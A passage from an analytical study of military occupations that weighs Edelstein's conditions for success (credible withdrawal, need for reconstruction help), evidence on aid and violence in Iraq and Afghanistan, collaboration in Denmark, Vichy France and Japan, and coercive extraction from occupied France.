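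| Low (12) | 0 | 2: Ili, South Korea | 10: Egypt, Cuba (twice), Philippines, Haiti, Dominican Republic, eastern Austria, West Bank and Gaza, Cambodia, Lebanon |

None of the twelve occupations with low credibility succeeded, compared with seven of the twelve with high or medium credibility. As with the shared external threat, most of the successes began between 1943 and 1945, but the difference also appears within those years. All six occupations with high or medium credibility that began then succeeded, while the two with low credibility, eastern Austria and South Korea, did not. Edelstein codes South Korea as having a shared threat, so the threat can't explain why it did worse than Japan. Outside those years the pattern is much weaker, with one success among six occupations with high or medium credibility and none among ten with low credibility.

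Some of the ratings are doubtful. Edelstein rates the credibility of the promise to leave as low for the first occupation of Cuba, even though the Teller amendment made the promise law and the Americans left within four years. He gives the Ryukyus a medium rating, even though the United States wanted to keep control of the islands and held them for twenty-seven years. Swapping these two ratings would leave two successes in six for medium credibility and one in twelve for low. The pattern would hold, but the low-credibility occupations would no longer all be failures.

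A bigger problem is that Edelstein assigned the ratings long afterwards, knowing how each occupation had ended. He accepts that credibility, like the perception of a shared threat, can be a result of success as well as a cause. Checking this would require knowing what people believed at the time. Edelstein rates West Germany's guarantee as highly credible, but most of the German community leaders the Americans surveyed in 1946 accepted the occupation without expecting it to end soon.

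## Reconstruction and prosperity

People may tolerate a long occupation because they need help to rebuild. The popular account, in which the Marshall Plan turned enemies into allies, combines three claims: that devastation makes people want an occupier's help, that aid reduces violence while foreign troops are there, and that economic growth makes people permanently loyal to the new order. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none explains why Germany and Japan were already so calm in 1945.

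### Does devastation help the occupier?

Edelstein argues that an occupation should go better after a destructive war. Defeat shows that the old regime can no longer provide for its people, so fewer of them stay loyal to it. The country may also be unable to rebuild alone, so people have a reason to tolerate foreigners who can help. The occupier, in turn, may want to stay because it feels responsible for the damage or fears that a country in ruins will become dangerous again.

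This is how he codes the need for help in his twenty-four cases.

| Help needed? | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (7) | 5: France, Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan | 0 | 2: Rhineland, eastern Austria |
| Partly (4) | 1: Ryukyus | 3: Ili, Palestine, Saar | 0 |
| No (13) | 1: North Korea | 1: South Korea | 11: Egypt, Cuba (twice), Philippines, Haiti, Dominican Republic, Istanbul, British Iraq, West Bank and Gaza, Cambodia, Lebanon |

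Five of the seven occupations where people needed help succeeded, and eleven of the thirteen where they did not need it failed. As with the other conditions, much of this pattern comes from the 1940s. Eight of the occupations began between 1943 and 1945, and the only one that failed was in eastern Austria, where people needed help. The two occupations in Korea did not fail, although Edelstein codes both halves of the country as not needing help.

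Some of Edelstein's codings are strange. He codes Cambodia in 1979 as not needing help, although the Khmer Rouge had just killed well over a million people and the country was close to famine. He codes the Ryukyus as a partial case, although the battle of Okinawa had killed perhaps a quarter of that island's people. If both cases move to the top row, that row has six successes in nine cases, so the pattern still holds. But Cambodia shows that an occupation can turn into a ten-year war even when the population desperately needs help.

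France is unusual for a different reason. The Allies who occupied it in 1815 made it pay them instead of helping it rebuild. The Soviets likewise took reparations from eastern Austria, which needed help about as much as the western zones did. Needing help gives people a reason to accept an occupier only if they expect the occupier to provide it.

Edelstein concludes that strategy during the war is critical because it can leave people needing the occupier's help, and he advises states that may have to occupy a country to fight with this in mind. One of his reasons for pessimism about Iraq in 2004 was that the invasion had left much of the old regime's foundation in place. Taken literally, his argument has the disturbing implication that an army should devastate a country it expects to govern.

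Destroying cities to make a later occupation easier would usually be illegal, because the Hague Regulations forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war demand it. Edelstein's cases also don't show that such destruction would help. Germany and Japan had both ruined cities and discredited regimes in 1945, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The Rhineland had suffered little damage when American troops arrived in 1918, since most of the fighting on the western front took place in France and Belgium, yet the Americans found almost no hatred there.

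Edelstein makes two points that further weaken the case for destruction. An occupier can sometimes win support by keeping wartime institutions, as the Americans did with the Japanese emperor. Occupations also go better where the territory has the resources to pay for its own reconstruction, and bombing destroys those resources. Western Germany still had such resources after the war. Its cities were in ruins, but its industrial plant was larger in 1945 than in 1936, and it still had its engineers and skilled workers.

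### Germany and Japan from hunger to recovery

Prosperity came late in both countries. The table gives the main events of the first six years.

| Year | Western Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Economy collapses; rations of about 1,550 calories a day in the American zone | Worst rice harvest in decades |
| 1946 | Rations in the American zone fall below 1,300 calories in spring; American relief programme begins | Huge food protests in Tokyo in May; American food shipments |
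| 1947 | Severe winter; more than 300,000 Ruhr miners strike over food | MacArthur bans a general strike; rapid inflation |
| 1948 | Currency reform in June; Marshall Plan supplies begin to arrive | Output recovers slowly; inflation continues |
| 1949 | Production keeps growing, but so does unemployment | The Dodge Line ends inflation and causes mass layoffs |
| 1950 | Food rationing ends; about two million unemployed early in the year | Korean War brings large American orders |

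The official rations were well below what a working adult needs, and people made up the difference on the black market if they could. In October 1947 Yamaguchi Yoshitada, a Tokyo judge, died of malnutrition after refusing to eat food bought illegally. The Americans originally planned to provide only enough relief to prevent starvation, disease and unrest that would endanger their troops, but they ended up sending far more, partly because of the Cold War. By the early 1950s West Germany had received about $3 billion in American aid, roughly half of it through the Marshall Plan, and Japan had received about $2 billion.

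Besides lacking food, Germany had far more money than there were goods to buy at the official prices, because the Nazi government had paid for the war by printing money while holding prices down. Farmers and manufacturers hoarded or bartered what they produced, and people used cigarettes as currency. On 20 June 1948 the western Allies replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. They kept wages at the same number of marks but wiped out more than 90 per cent of the value of most savings. Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy in the British and American zones, lifted many price controls at the same time.

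Goods appeared in the shops within days, because sellers now wanted the money. Recorded industrial output rose from about half of its 1936 level in June to more than three-quarters by December. Part of this increase was probably output that firms had previously hidden. Most Marshall Plan aid arrived later, so it can't have started the recovery, but it paid for imports that German factories needed to keep running. Not all workers benefited at once. Prices rose faster than wages, and in November about nine million people stopped work for a day in protest.

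Japan's recovery took longer. Wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949. Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker whom Washington sent to stop the inflation, made the Japanese government balance its budget and cut its subsidies and loans to industry, and he fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar. His programme, the Dodge Line, stopped the inflation but put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. Marcum counts economic stabilisation among the costly American demands that Japanese politicians resisted and the occupiers had to dictate. The boom began only with the Korean War, when the American army started buying supplies in Japan.

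Japan also paid for much of this itself. According to Edelstein, it paid twice as much in occupation costs as it received in American aid. These figures make the exchange look worse for Japan than it was, because Japan paid mostly in yen, for things like buildings and labour, while the aid brought food and raw materials that it had almost no dollars to buy. Still, it is hard to argue that the Americans bought the population's goodwill when the Japanese government was paying more than they were.

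### What prosperity can explain

In both countries order came years before prosperity, and hunger does not seem to have driven people to attack the occupiers. In 1946 and 1947, when hunger was worst, there were strikes and demonstrations, but almost nobody attacked the troops. The French zone of Germany was hungrier than the American zone for much of this time, and it had no insurgency either.

American food may well have prevented something worse. We don't know what would have happened if millions had starved, and the Americans expected unrest. Living standards also seem to have affected opinion of the occupiers, since approval of the Americans in their zone dipped while food was short. But the dip had no visible effect on violence, which stayed very low throughout.

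Order also helped to produce prosperity, because the Americans could impose painful reforms on a population that was already calm. The currency reform wiped out savings, and the Dodge Line put people out of work. An elected government would have struggled to survive either policy, and an occupier facing an armed revolt might not have risked them.

Prosperity is a much better explanation of what happened after the occupations ended. By the usual estimates, income per head in both countries returned to its late-1930s level only in about 1953–55. In 1951 a West German polling institute asked people when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off. Only 2 per cent chose the present, while more than 40 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war. By 1963 about 60 per cent chose the present. Growth probably caused much of this change. Germany's previous democracy collapsed after the Depression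 left about six million people unemployed, which suggests that prosperity mattered. But by 1963 West Germans had also had fourteen years of stable elected government, and many older voters had died. Moreover, the poll measured contentment rather than loyalty, and a contented population might still abandon its institutions in a slump.

### Buying quiet in Iraq

Iraq provides a better test of whether aid reduces violence than Germany or Japan, where there was so little violence to reduce. From 2003, American commanders in Iraq could fund local projects such as repairing schools and water pipes, mostly through the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP). *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) examined about $3 billion of this spending. Almost all of it came after the formal occupation had ended, but while foreign troops were still fighting an insurgency.

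In their theory, an army needs tips from the public to find insurgents. Better services give people more reason to prefer government control, so they pass on more tips, and the government can prevent more attacks.

Berman and colleagues tested this with records of attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces in all 104 Iraqi districts, grouped into half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. Commanders spent more in violent places, so a simple comparison makes the spending look harmful. The researchers therefore checked whether violence within each district fell when spending there rose. They also accounted for existing trends in each district and for the different course of the war in Sunni areas.

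From 2007, each extra dollar of spending per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. Average spending was $10.56 per resident. If every dollar had the same effect, spending at that level would prevent about 17 attacks per 100,000 people, or 29 per cent of the whole-period average of 58.6. Between 2004 and 2006, however, the spending had no measurable benefit.

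Each dollar per head spent on CERP projects of up to $50,000 was associated with about 5 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, compared with 0.8 fewer for larger CERP projects. Other American reconstruction programmes spent more than six times as much as CERP and did not reduce violence. Districts with higher unemployment had, if anything, fewer attacks, which is evidence against the common idea that jobs keep young men out of an insurgency.

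Aid began to reduce violence in 2007, when the United States sent more troops, moved them out of large bases and had them deal more closely with local leaders. Berman and colleagues credit the new tactics, which they think taught commanders what people needed. They point out that the result holds outside Baghdad, although most of the extra troops went to the capital and its surroundings. But in a follow-up study of Iraq, Berman, Felter and Shapiro found that aid reduced violence more where there were more troops, as well as where projects were small and development experts were available. On this evidence, aid seems to have worked by making soldiers more effective, and relying on it as a substitute for them would be risky.

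Local politics is another possible explanation. Sunni leaders in Anbar province had begun to turn against the insurgents in 2006, before the new strategy. A deal with a sheikh could bring both more projects and fewer attacks to his district, so the two could be correlated even if the projects did not reduce the attacks.

### Other studies of aid and violence

Most studies of Afghanistan did not find the same effect. Travers Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that CERP spending there had no discernible effect on violence between 2005 and 2009. Zürcher's *The impact of development aid on organised violence* (2020) reports that another replication found no effect, while a third found that small projects reduced violence and larger ones increased it. A fourth study found that spending reduced violence in districts that already had a large military base and increased it in those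 that did not.

*What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (Zürcher, 2017) reviewed 19 studies and concluded that aid in a conflict zone is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. For his 2020 update, Zürcher screened more than 11,000 studies and kept 32 that made a serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without the aid. They covered 34 distinct cases. Aid increased violence in fourteen, had no effect in eight, reduced violence in seven and had mixed effects in five.

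This count is weaker evidence than it looks because it gives small and large studies equal weight, and nine of the studies examined the same programme, CERP. Before Zürcher merged some duplicates, 21 of the 36 cases came from Afghanistan or Iraq. Bitzer et al. (2025) also warn in *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics in Africa* that studies in this field are rarely comparable because they cover different countries and periods. It is safer to conclude that aid often fails to reduce violence than that it usually increases violence.

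According to Zürcher, aid can fail because insurgents attack projects that they fear will win people over, or because they steal or tax the money. One study found that violence rose after commanders rushed to spend their remaining budgets at the end of the financial year, when they had little time to check who was getting the money. Zürcher thinks aid is most likely to help when a respected authority distributes it fairly, the projects are small and useful, the community is united, and the insurgents are local people with grievances who are too weak to sabotage the work. He admits that these conditions are rare.

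The best experiment he describes fits this account. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Program gave villages grants averaging about $30,000 for projects they chose. In each of ten districts, researchers randomly assigned 25 of 50 villages to receive the grants. In eight districts the programme improved people's opinion of the government and, after a year or more, reduced security incidents. It did neither in the other two, in the east near Pakistan, where violence was already high and insurgents could cross the border.

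Postwar Germany and Japan met most of Zürcher's conditions. No armed group could rob the food convoys or kill the people who worked with the Americans. The success of aid there is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an active insurgency.

### Afghanistan's Marshall Plan

In April 2002, President George W. Bush called for a Marshall Plan for Afghanistan. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the United States had appropriated about $144.7 billion for reconstruction by mid-2021, more than it spent on the original Marshall Plan after adjusting for inflation. American officials expected security, public services and a growing economy to make Afghans see their government as capable and legitimate, which would then reduce support for the Taliban.

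Afghanistan's income per head rose from $117 in 2001 to $669 in 2012, but most of this growth came from foreign spending, and it did not last. In 2020 the government received about $8.6 billion in grants and raised only $2.28 billion itself. The new political order also gained little loyalty. Only an estimated 10 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election, though fear of attacks must have kept many people at home.

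SIGAR argues that the comparison with Europe and Japan was wrong from the start. Europe and Japan had modern economies that the war had damaged, whereas the Americans in Afghanistan were trying to create institutions the country had never had. This supports Edelstein's point about local resources. About 70 per cent of Afghans were undernourished in 2001, so they needed help at least as much as Germans had, but they had far fewer resources to sustain what the foreigners built.

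The effort to win over contested districts went badly too. SIGAR's *Stabilization* (2018) examined a $4.7 billion American programme, most of it spent after 2009, and found that the money often worsened conflicts and increased support for insurgents. The coalition began with the most dangerous districts, which it struggled to secure, so Afghans elsewhere saw few communities benefit from turning against the Taliban. Superiors often judged commanders by how much money they spent.

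Gains from the programmes rarely outlasted the presence of foreign troops and civilians. The programmes worked best where government forces were already firmly in control and some local government existed, which is also where they were least needed. *Aid and Stabilization in Afghanistan*, a review by the United States Institute of Peace, was less harsh, but it still found that such programmes generally had only a modest impact on violence.

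SIGAR attributes part of the failure to American officials' mistaken belief that communities were unstable because the government was absent. Often the problem was how the government behaved when it was present. The Taliban had stabilised some of the same places with little more than basic law and order. SIGAR also found that American aid and contracts enriched some of the Afghan elite and drove people from rival groups towards the insurgency.

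## Governing through native elites and officials

The Americans in Afghanistan worked through local power-holders, including corrupt ones, because they had little choice. An occupier needs people to collect taxes, run the railways and settle land disputes, but few of its own staff speak the language or know who has influence in each town. It also lacks authority, so a farmer who would hand over his rifle to a magistrate he has known for years may well hide it from a foreign lieutenant.

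Colonial empires had the same problem. In the late 1930s, according to the historian Strayer, France governed about 15 million people in West Africa with 385 French administrators and more than 50,000 African chiefs. That is about one French administrator for every 39,000 people and one chief for every 300.

Collaboration is work by members of the occupied population that helps the occupier govern. Since the Second World War the word has suggested treason, especially in France and Germany, but scholars also use it neutrally for any such work, regardless of motive.

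### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In a 1972 essay, the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that collaboration explained both how a handful of European officials had controlled large societies in Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded the Europeans to leave.

In his account, foreign rule rests on two linked bargains. The foreigners offer local leaders money, offices, trade or support against their rivals, and the leaders supply taxes, labour and order. The leaders, in turn, give their own people protection and favours in return for obedience. Foreign rule lasts as long as enough leaders can keep both bargains. If one group of collaborators fails, the foreigners can try another, but they have to leave when there are no groups left to try.

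Robinson argued that empires needed local help. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues say this may be something of a truism, but add that most earlier historians had largely ignored it. They think Robinson concentrated too much on elites, and they extend his idea to clerks, interpreters and soldiers. They also stress that cooperation was often far from voluntary, since colonial states usually turned to violence when it failed. Empires sometimes created their own shortage of collaborators. In the late nineteenth century, colonial governments began replacing chiefs with bureaucracies, and so lost touch with their subjects.

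Robinson's theory is hard to test. It can't be proved wrong if the only evidence that collaborators have run out is that the foreigners left, so a test has to establish who stopped cooperating and when. In Afghanistan, government forces gave up after the United States had decided to leave, which is the reverse of the order Robinson would predict. In Denmark, the elected government stopped cooperating with the Germans in 1943, but the occupation continued for almost two more years.

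The theory works better as a claim that losing collaborators forces an occupier to send more of its own people or accept less control. An occupier that already plans to leave is likely to give up sooner than an empire would.

### The occupier as principal

Marcum analyzes occupations as what economists call a principal-agent problem. The occupier (the principal) relies on a local elite (the agent) whose aims differ from its own and whose work it can't fully observe, and Marcum expects agents to shirk.

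Local leaders have their own aims. In May 1945 the Americans appointed Fritz Schäffer, a conservative Catholic, to head the government of Bavaria. They wanted him to remove Nazis from office, but he wanted a working administration. They dismissed him after four months. Four years later he became West Germany's finance minister.

Local leaders also know more about their country's politics than the occupier does, and can use this against it. When the United States pressed Japan to rearm in 1951, Prime Minister Yoshida resisted, citing the new constitution and public opposition. John Foster Dulles, the American negotiator, could not easily check how strong that opposition was. By several accounts, Yoshida quietly encouraged Japanese socialists to demonstrate against rearmament while Dulles was in Tokyo.

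The third difficulty is that leaders who comply with the occupier may suffer for it at home, losing an election, their reputation or sometimes their lives. A Nazi assassination squad shot Franz Oppenhoff dead within five months of the Americans making him mayor of Aachen in 1944. Marcum argues that earlier studies largely overlooked these risks, and that an occupier can overcome the elite's reluctance by dictating terms.

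Even if the occupier can force a leader to obey, doing so may destroy his value. Suppose that a leader carries out a share *x* of what the occupier demands, and that a share 1 − *kx* of the population still follows him, where *k* measures how much people dislike the demands. What the occupier actually gets is:

*x*(1 − *kx*)

If *k* is 1, a leader who grants everything loses all his followers and delivers nothing. The occupier does best with a leader who grants half its demands, which gets it a quarter of what it wanted. If people dislike the demands twice as much, so that *k* is 2, the occupier does best with a leader who grants a quarter of them, and it gets an eighth. If *k* is a half, the leader can grant everything and still keep half his followers.

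Real leaders don't lose followers as neatly as the model assumes, but it explains why a sensible occupier might tolerate some defiance. It also suggests that an occupier finds good agents most easily when its demands are fairly popular, which is also when it needs those agents least.

Appointing a leader who has little following to begin with creates a different problem, because such a leader saves the foreign rulers very little work. Crowder (1964), in *Indirect Rule-French and British Style*, describes how British colonial officers were supposed to advise chiefs and rarely interfere, but interfered more often than they thought they should when a chief's traditional authority was questionable.

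### Why people collaborate

Some collaborators share the occupier's aims. Many German Social Democrats wanted the Nazis out of public life at least as much as the Americans did, and French fascists wanted a German victory. These collaborators are the most reliable agents, but they may have few followers. The Danish Nazi Party won about 2 per cent of the vote in a parliamentary election that the Germans allowed in March 1943.

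Others collaborate for gain. Strayer notes that Indian princes and African rulers kept much of their status under colonial rule and often became much richer. Ghulam Husain Khan, an Indian official whom Bührer and colleagues discuss, offered his services to the British in the 1770s although he thought they were draining Bengal's wealth. People who collaborate for gain have a reason to stop once they expect the occupier to leave or lose.

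An occupier needs few resources to make local officials cooperate out of fear, but insurgents can frighten them too. A policeman who is afraid of the occupier today may be more afraid of the insurgents next year, particularly if the occupier has announced a departure date.

The fourth motive is to protect one's own people. An official may stay in his post because he expects a foreigner or a local extremist to replace him and do worse. Such officials can be very useful to an occupier because they are often competent and respected. But they intend to refuse some demands, although pressure can shift the point at which they refuse.

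Most collaborators probably had several of these motives, and those who had worked with a defeated occupier had strong reason to emphasize the noblest one afterwards. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the head of France's wartime government, claimed in his defense in 1944 that he had tried to be a shield for the French.

### Denmark and Vichy France

The German occupations of Denmark and France are two of the best examples of a foreign power governing through a native administration, though Edelstein's cases exclude them because they were wartime conquests.

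Werner Best, a Nazi jurist, compared Germany's occupation administrations in 1941. He served as an administrator in both countries, according to Oorlogsbronnen's *Werner Best diary*. Historians usually trace the table's approximate German staff numbers to his survey.

| Territory | Foreign administrators | Population | People per administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 90 | 3.85 million | 43,000 |
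| Occupied zone of France | About 1,500 | About 23 million | 15,000 |
| French West Africa | 385 | About 15 million | 39,000 |

These numbers leave out soldiers and police, so they understate the manpower Germany used in the occupations. But they show how little of the daily work of government the Germans had to do themselves.

Denmark surrendered within hours of Germany's invasion on 9 April 1940, and its king, parliament, courts and police stayed in place. Germany promised not to interfere in domestic affairs and dealt with the Danish government through its embassy. In a Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, prosecutors described this embassy and the Danish Nazi Party as the main instruments for usurping Danish sovereignty. But the party was of little use because so few Danes supported it.

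Danish autonomy in domestic affairs was limited even before 1943, although EHRI's *Denmark*, a country report by a network of Holocaust archives, calls it complete until then. According to Aarhus University, the Danish government brought in new ministers and replaced its foreign minister in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France. In November 1941 Denmark signed the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism. EHRI's *Danish Reports* describes how the limits of cooperation kept moving, and the government came to accept things it had considered unacceptable in April 1940.

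In August 1943, after strikes and sabotage had spread, the Germans demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs, and the Danish government finally refused. EHRI says the government resigned, while Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Denmark under German Occupation* says the German military commander deposed it after it refused to declare a state of emergency. Either way, the Germans lost their political partners but kept the administration, because senior civil servants went on running the ministries. Robinson's theory, which focuses on leaders, does not really account for this.

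The Germans had to use more force afterwards. They disarmed the Danish army, which resisted, and in September 1944 they arrested about 2,000 Danish policemen, whom they no longer trusted, and deported them to concentration camps.

France was a bigger and more willing partner. Under the armistice of June 1940, Germany occupied the north and west, and Pétain's government, based in the southern town of Vichy, administered the rest. Its civil service also formally covered the occupied zone, but had to follow German orders there. Many of Vichy's leaders believed in much of what they were doing. In October 1940 they passed a law excluding Jews from public office, which the Germans had not asked for.

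The arrangement gave the Germans a police force they could not have supplied themselves. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days. Pierre Laval, who headed the government under Pétain, hoped complying with such demands would win France a better place in a German-dominated Europe. France gained very little, and in November 1942 the Germans occupied the southern zone too.

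Vichy's orders then became less useful to Germany. When Laval's government made labour service in Germany compulsory in February 1943, many young men went into hiding, and some of them joined the resistance. Vichy relied increasingly on the Milice, a militia of committed collaborators whom most French people came to hate. This is roughly the trade-off in the model above, although Germany's defeats in Russia and North Africa would have weakened Vichy anyway.

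Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II* reports that 77 of about 5,600 Danish Jews died in the camps, compared with 741 of about 1,400 Norwegian Jews. Germany governed Norway through its own commissioner and later also a Norwegian Nazi government, so on these numbers Denmark's policy of collaboration seems to have helped shield its Jews.

Most Danish Jews survived because they escaped to Sweden in October 1943, after the Danish government had fallen, with the help of ordinary Danes and a warning from a German diplomat. The government's cooperation with the Germans probably gave them three years in which the war turned against Germany. It also helped that, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Germans were eager for good relations with the Danes. In France, about three-quarters of the Jews survived, but Vichy's police had arrested many of those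 who died, so Pétain's claim to have been a shield is hard to accept.

### Keeping the emperor

The Americans governed Japan through its existing ministers and officials because, according to Edelstein, they knew too little of the language and culture to govern it directly. The most controversial decision was to keep Emperor Hirohito, in whose name Japan had fought the war. His broadcast on 15 August 1945 told the Japanese that the war was over, and millions of armed men laid down their weapons with very little trouble.

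In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that putting the Japanese emperor on trial might require at least a million troops and several hundred thousand imported administrators. He wanted to keep the emperor, so he had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody could test the estimate. But Edelstein also thinks keeping the emperor reduced opposition to the occupation.

The Americans took away the emperor's power but preserved his prestige, and they used his position to put pressure on Japanese officials. In February 1946 they rejected a cautious Japanese draft of a new constitution, wrote their own in about a week, and told Japanese ministers that accepting it was the best way to protect the emperor. The cabinet gave in, and the new constitution made him a symbol of the state with no powers of government. Because Japanese conservatives cared more about the throne than about almost anything else,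 the threat to the emperor made reluctant ministers comply without losing their followers.

Keeping the emperor led to a less honest account of the war. The Allied tribunal in Tokyo tried Hirohito's ministers and generals but not Hirohito, which made it easier for other Japanese to avoid asking about their own responsibility.

The Americans barred about 200,000 people from public office in Japan, according to Edelstein. Roughly four-fifths of them were military officers and fewer than 2,000 were civil servants, so the ministries survived almost intact. The purge did reach the top of politics. Hatoyama Ichiro was about to become prime minister in May 1946 when the Americans barred him, so Yoshida took the job, and Hatoyama did not become prime minister until 1954.

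### Denazification in the American zone

In Germany the Americans began with direct rule, in which the occupier's own staff hold the senior positions. Under a policy called denazification, they were to remove people associated with the Nazi Party from significant offices. Americans would fill these posts until they had trained enough acceptable Germans.

Denazification was a huge task because millions of people had joined the Nazi Party, including many teachers, judges and engineers. From March 1946 the Americans passed most of the work to German tribunals. About 13 million adults in the American zone filled in questionnaires, and more than 3 million of them came under the denazification law. The tribunals tried about 950,000 people and classed only around 1,600 as major offenders. They often dealt with minor cases first, so some of the worst offenders were judged after enthusiasm for the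 process had faded.

Denazification also became unpopular. In the military government's surveys, the share of people in the zone who were satisfied with it fell from 57 per cent in March 1946 to 17 per cent in May 1949. Some critics thought it was too harsh on low-ranking party members, and others thought it was too soft on important ones.

By 1949 the Americans had abandoned the policy. Edelstein attributes this to the Cold War and the urgent need to rebuild Germany. A 1951 law let most of the dismissed officials return to public service. According to the historian Tony Judt, 94 per cent of judges and prosecutors in Bavaria that year were former Nazis.

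Both occupations therefore ended with many of the old officials in place, although the process was longer and more painful in Germany. Denazification still kept compromised people out of office in the first years, when local governments and new parties were forming. By the time these people returned, they had to serve institutions that other Germans had built. Many did so obediently, which suggests that they had originally been motivated by career rather than belief.

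### Haiti's puppet government

In August 1915, with American marines in control of the capital, Haiti's legislature elected Philippe Sudré Dartiguenave president. The Americans had chosen him because he was willing to accept their terms. Haiti kept its president and ministers, but an American officer commanded its police force and Americans controlled its finances.

In 1917 the police dissolved Haiti's legislature after it refused to pass a constitution that the Americans wanted. The occupiers put the constitution to a popular vote in June 1918, and the official result was 98,225 to 768 in favor. The new constitution allowed foreigners to own land, which Haiti had banned since independence. The country did not elect another legislature until 1930.

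Edelstein quotes Smedley Butler, a marine officer who had helped run the occupation, on how such elections worked. In one case the organisers found 400 people who would vote for their candidate, announced the polls five minutes before they opened, and closed them about two hours later. "Our candidates always win," Butler said. His remarks, made in 1929, also covered Nicaragua, so some of these details may describe elections there.

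The Americans could not tell from a 99 per cent vote what Haitians would tolerate. A rebellion broke out in the countryside later in 1918, largely because the police had been forcing peasants to build roads without pay, and marines killed thousands of Haitians while suppressing it. The president could do little to calm people who considered him an American employee.

Dartiguenave wasn't very obedient. In 1920 he resisted American financial demands, and the American financial adviser stopped paying his and his ministers' salaries until they gave way. His successor, Louis Borno, cooperated more readily. Strikes and riots broke out against Borno's government and the Americans in 1929, and the United States began planning its withdrawal soon afterwards.

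### Is indirect rule any better?

Edelstein finds the arguments for indirect and direct rule evenly balanced. Indirect rule can reassure people that they will control their own future, but it can make their government look like the occupier's lackey. Direct rule avoids relying on officials of doubtful loyalty and may signal that the occupier is serious about rebuilding, but it looks more like colonialism. Since indirect rule had some success in Japan and direct rule had some in Germany, he concludes that the choice isn't critical to making a promise of withdrawal credible.

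Two countries are a weak test, and Edelstein didn't code the form of rule for his other cases. Those cases can be roughly classified by whether native leaders or foreigners held the top administrative posts for most of the occupation.

| Form of rule | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly indirect (13) | 5: France, Italy, western Austria, Japan, North Korea | 0 | 8: Egypt, Haiti, Istanbul, Rhineland, British Iraq, eastern Austria, Cambodia, Lebanon |
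| Mainly direct (11) | 2: West Germany, Ryukyus | 4: Ili, Palestine, Saar, South Korea | 5: Cuba (twice), Philippines, Dominican Republic, West Bank and Gaza |

The figures support Edelstein's verdict. Indirect rule succeeded in 38 per cent of cases and direct rule in 18 per cent, but if mixed results count as successes, direct rule does better, by 55 per cent to 38. Several of the classifications are debatable. The Ryukyus, for example, had a native government from 1952 under close American control. Counting them as indirect rule would raise its success rate to 43 per cent, but direct rule would still lead, at 50 per cent, if mixed results counted as successes.

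The most useful comparison is between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share an island. The United States occupied both during the First World War for much the same reasons. It kept a Haitian president, but in the Dominican Republic an American naval officer governed with other officers as his ministers. Both occupations met armed resistance and failed.

If indirect rule did have a better record, it could be because occupiers use it where they find a functioning government willing to cooperate. The Americans could work through Japan's government because it had survived the war and was ready to obey, while Germany's had collapsed.

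## Occupations held by force without consent

A coercive occupier keeps control without the population's acceptance, mainly through surveillance, punishment and people's dependence on it. Germany took an enormous amount from occupied France in the Second World War, although few French people wanted the Germans there. If coercion works reliably, an occupier does not need a common enemy or a believable promise to leave, at least while it stays.

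*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues that ruthless conquerors can extract more from a modern country than they spend holding it. Many international relations scholars used to expect nationalists to strike, sabotage and fight until the territory cost more to hold than it yielded, which Liberman calls the "quagmire" view. His comparison leaves out the cost of conquering the territory and of any retaliation by other states, and he concedes that conquest usually doesn't pay once those costs are included.

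### Why people keep working

Industrial countries produce far more than their people need to survive, so a conqueror has more to take. Their people also depend more on systems that an occupier can control. A peasant with a cow and a potato field can feed himself through a long occupation, but a welder in Lille buys food with wages from a factory that needs coal, electricity and a working railway. Whoever controls those things, and the ration cards, can tell him to work or starve. Good roads and telephones also help the police find troublemakers and reach them quickly.

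Resistance to an occupier is a collective action problem. Everyone who dislikes the occupier would gain if it left, including those who leave the risk of resisting to others. Informers make the problem much worse, because resisters have to find each other and the first person a resister approaches may report him. Most people therefore keep working, which gives employers and officials more reason to cooperate too.

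A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the police can arrest *K* people at a demonstration and that *N* people turn up, with *N* larger than *K*. Each demonstrator's chance of arrest is *K*/*N*. If taking part is worth *b* to someone and an arrest would cost him *P*, he should go only if:

*b* > *P* × *K*/*N*

If *b* is 1, *P* is 20 and *K* is 1,000, demonstrating makes sense only if more than 20,000 people are going. If everyone expects a crowd of 5,000, they all stay at home, and if everyone expects 70,000, they all go. People can therefore be silent one week and in the streets the next without changing their opinions. Surveillance keeps *N* small by helping the authorities break up groups before they grow.

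### Western Europe, 1940–44

France is the best example of how much a conqueror can extract. Under the armistice, the French central bank had to credit a German account with 400 million francs a day, which was more than the Germans could spend at first. They used the money to buy French goods. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, gives the yearly totals:

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
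|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, these payments came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP, or 147 per cent including goods the Germans looted in 1940. The victors of 1815 had demanded about a fifth of a year's GDP. The wartime percentages may be slightly too high, because they leave out a black market that may have reached 15–20 per cent of GDP.

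The French state did most of the collecting. The Vichy government covered 30 per cent of the cost with taxes, 36 per cent by borrowing and 34 per cent by creating money. Official adult rations fell from 2,500 calories a day to a low of 1,200. White says Germany needed few troops to keep control. In mid-1942 it had only about 3,000 police in the occupied zone, while France had roughly 100,000 policemen and gendarmes.

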